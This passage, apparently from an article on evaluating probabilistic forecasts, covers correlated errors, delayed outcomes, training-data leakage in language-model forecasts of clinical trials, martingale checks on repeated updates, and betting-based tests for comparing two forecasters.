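The calculations above treat the questions as independent. But one interest rate decision can settle questions about bond yields, house prices and the exchange rate, and if the decision is a surprise, the model will be wrong about all of them together.

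Correlated errors can make an honest model fail. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in 100 clusters of ten, the model answers them all on one day, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the cumulative error is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times V_n, the variance for independent errors. An honest model therefore falls outside the usual band of ±1.96√V_n about 31% of the time instead of 5%. For this test, the benchmark provides only as much information as about 270 independent questions.

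The outcomes of the cancer trials are probably related when the trials belong to the same drug programme. Fezzi scored forecasts by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A simple text model scored 0.667 when it could learn from other trials of the same drug programme, but at most 0.597 when it could not.

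The tester can repair the test by having the bettor divide the money equally among the questions in a cluster. The tester then multiplies the bettor's wealth by the average of the ten factors, which has an expected value of 1 for an honest model, however strongly the outcomes depend on one another. The tester can multiply these averages across clusters only if the clusters are independent or resolve one after another, with new forecasts in between. The repaired test is slower because ten related questions may provide little more evidence than one.

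### Outcomes that arrive late or out of order

Suppose a model forecasts in January what inflation will be in March and what the central bank will decide in April. As with overlapping weather forecasts, a bettor who has seen the March figure may profit by betting against the April forecast even if the model was honest.

Delayed outcomes do no harm if the questions are unrelated, because earlier outcomes then don't help the bettor. For related questions, the tester can ask the model for a new forecast after every outcome. If that is impossible, the tester can use the multi-step correction from the section on betting. If the questions have different horizons, the tester needs a separate series for each set of non-overlapping questions, and a benchmark with many long-running questions may have only a few in each series.

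Questions such as "Will this company go bankrupt by 31 December?" pose a harder problem because they can resolve as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 unrelated questions of this kind, each with an honest forecast of 30%, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about 150 questions have resolved, all as "yes". A tester who scores only resolved questions would reject the honest model after a handful of outcomes.

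Waiting until the end of the year doesn't always help. Many benchmarks, including that of Dai and colleagues, select questions that resolved within a set period. This includes early "yes" answers to questions with later deadlines and excludes "yes" answers that came before the period began. The two effects cancel out if people add new questions at a steady rate. If the number of new one-year questions doubles every year, about 38% of the selected questions about events with a true probability of 30% will have resolved "yes".

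Testers can fix this by selecting questions by deadline and counting none of them before its deadline, even if the answer is already known. A tester who can't wait that long can ask each month whether the event will happen within the next month, as long as it hasn't happened yet. Each of these questions has a fixed end, and an honest model passes at the usual rate.

Clinical trials have the same asymmetry, because a trial can stop at any time but can be completed only at the end. Stopped trials are therefore overrepresented among recent trials with a known result. This may partly explain why 84.2% of the trials in Fezzi's data that began by 2015 were completed, compared with 75.4% of those that began later.

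### Outcomes in the training data

If a model learned in training that an event happened, it can assign that event 100% and be right. This leakage can let a model with no forecasting ability pass the test, but it doesn't cause an honest model to fail. A record built on leaked outcomes is weak evidence of how well the model will forecast future events.

Fezzi found that outcomes leaked into the cancer trial forecasts in two ways, the first of which was through the registry. Once a trial is over, the enrolment field shows how many patients joined, and a trial that stopped early has fewer than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.755, while planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure a real forecaster would have, gave 0.455.

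Many of the trials were also in the models' training data. The models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials when given a description without the title. The figure was still 36% to 66% for trials with results posted since 2025, so selecting trials by the date of their results doesn't solve the problem.

The remedy is to use outcomes that became known only after the model's training ended and show the model each record as it stood before the outcome. Claude's AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.722 and GPT-5.5's from 0.874 to 0.647 on 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's cutoff date in December 2025.

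Claude's training ended later than GPT-5.5's, so it could have seen some of these outcomes. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen. It was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. But the second group had only 43 trials, nine of which stopped, so the comparison is imprecise.

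Li and colleagues counted questions as safe from leakage if they resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, including one of January 2026. Some of the outcomes could therefore have been in those models' training data.

### Repeated updates on one question

A model can also update its forecast of a single event every day, but scoring each update as a separate forecast would be a mistake. If an honest model forecasts 70% every day for 100 days and the event doesn't happen, one outcome produces 100 errors of 70 percentage points.

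A tester can check how the forecast moves over time. An honest forecast is a martingale, so its changes average zero and aren't correlated with one another. If it starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, the squares of all its changes, including the last one, add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that average is 0.25, the same total as 25 moves of ten percentage points. A model whose squared changes regularly add up to much more than p(1 − p) is overreacting to news.

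Observers often judge a forecast by its worst moment, such as the day it gave 90% to a candidate who later lost. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, calculate how often this should happen. Suppose an honest forecast starts at 50% and moves continuously. To keep its average at 50%, it must reach 90% in 5/9 of all cases, because every path that doesn't reach 90% ends at zero. In one tenth of the cases where it reaches 90%, or 1/18 of all cases, the event doesn't happen. Since the event doesn't happen in half of all cases, the forecast reaches 90% in 1/9, or about 11%, of those.

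In general, the share of failures in which a forecast that started at p reached x or more is

p/(1 − p) · (1 − x)/x

This is an upper limit if the forecast moves in jumps, because a forecast that jumps from 80% to 97% skips over 90% and then has less than a 10% chance of failing.

When an honest forecaster predicts a contest between two opponents, the chance that it ever gives the eventual loser a probability of x or more is at most 1/x − 1, provided neither opponent started above x. This limit falls to 5% at x = 95.2%. A tester can therefore reject a forecaster on one question, at the 5% level, if it ever gave the losing side 95.2% or more, no matter how many times it updated its forecast. On 5 November 2019, for example, ESPN's published forecast gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, and the Bulls lost. An honest forecaster has at most a 3.2% chance of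 ever giving the eventual loser a probability that high.

One lost game out of thousands proves nothing, so Pipping-Gamón and Wyner examined whole leagues from 2018 to 2024. For each game, they calculated how extreme the losing team's highest forecast chance of winning was, given its starting forecast. At most 5% of an honest forecaster's games should fall in the most extreme 5%. The share was 4.5% of 1,848 American football games and 6.3% of 8,276 basketball games. The basketball excess of 1.3 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The precision of this result depends on the number of games, not on the almost 3.9 million forecast updates made during them.

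The games weren't independent either, because each team plays many times. To allow for this, the researchers drew teams at random with replacement within each season and weighted each game by the product of the number of times its two teams were drawn. They repeated this 9,999 times to see how much the results varied. The same method could work for forecasting questions that overlap in a similar way, such as questions about trade disputes between pairs of countries.

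### Comparing two models

Someone choosing between two models may need to know only which one forecasts better, not whether either is honest. This often takes less data to determine, because an outcome that both models rated unlikely affects their scores in similar ways. When two forecasts differ by five percentage points, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

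*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, by Henzi and Ziegel, uses betting to test whether one forecaster is better than another. Suppose model A says 60% and model B says 80%. Under the Brier score, A has the better expected score if the true probability is below the midpoint, 70%, and B does if it is above. A bettor who trusts B therefore bets at odds based on 70%, multiplying their wealth by 0.8/0.7 if the event happens and by 0.2/0.3 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 80% every time, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 times its starting value after about 116 questions. A bet against A's own forecast of 60% would take only about 33, because it is easier to show that A is wrong than that B is better.

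Like the earlier bets, this one remains valid if the tester stops early, but it tests the strict hypothesis that A is at least as good as B on every question. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that B was better on at least one question. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would eventually reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and a careless reader might conclude that the Sunday forecaster is the better choice.

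Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in score so far. The differences on each question, minus their expected values, add up to a martingale, so the bands based on observed errors apply to the sum. This gives a confidence sequence for one forecaster's average advantage over the other, without assuming that the advantage stays constant or that either forecaster is honest.

One study compared forecasts for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. After the last game, Las Vegas betting odds had a lower Brier score than FiveThirtyEight, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.0006 to 0.0027. The e-value against the claim that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good was 2,979. Even a constant forecast of 50% had a Brier score only 0.007 to 0.011 higher than the odds, so there was little room for any forecaster to do much better than the others.

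Both pairs of researchers also compared methods for forecasting rain at four European airports, and their conclusions depended on the hypothesis they tested. One method used the spread of the weather simulations as a measure of uncertainty, and a simpler version left it out. For one-day forecasts in Brussels, the fuller method had a Brier score of 0.117 and the simpler one had 0.118. Henzi and Ziegel's e-value against the simpler version was above 100, which is overwhelming evidence that the fuller method was better on some days. Choe and Ramdas tested the average difference and found that it was not significant in Brussels, though it was in Frankfurt and Zurich.

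The betting test was weaker for forecasts made further ahead. In Brussels, the e-value for the same two methods fell to 3.4 for five-day forecasts, while a conventional test of the average gave a p-value of 0.0003. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the fall to how they combine overlapping forecasts. Language models often forecast events months ahead, so this loss of power would affect them more.

Li and colleagues compared older and newer versions of language models on the same questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 higher than Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant decline in performance. The difference varied by topic. On 115 weather questions the two models scored almost the same, at 0.129 and 0.123, while on 34 geopolitics questions the newer model scored 0.229 and the older one 0.102. That is too few questions to draw a conclusion about geopolitics, but the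 gap justifies further testing. A tester can do this with Henzi and Ziegel's method by betting only on questions about one topic, as long as they choose the topic before seeing the outcomes.
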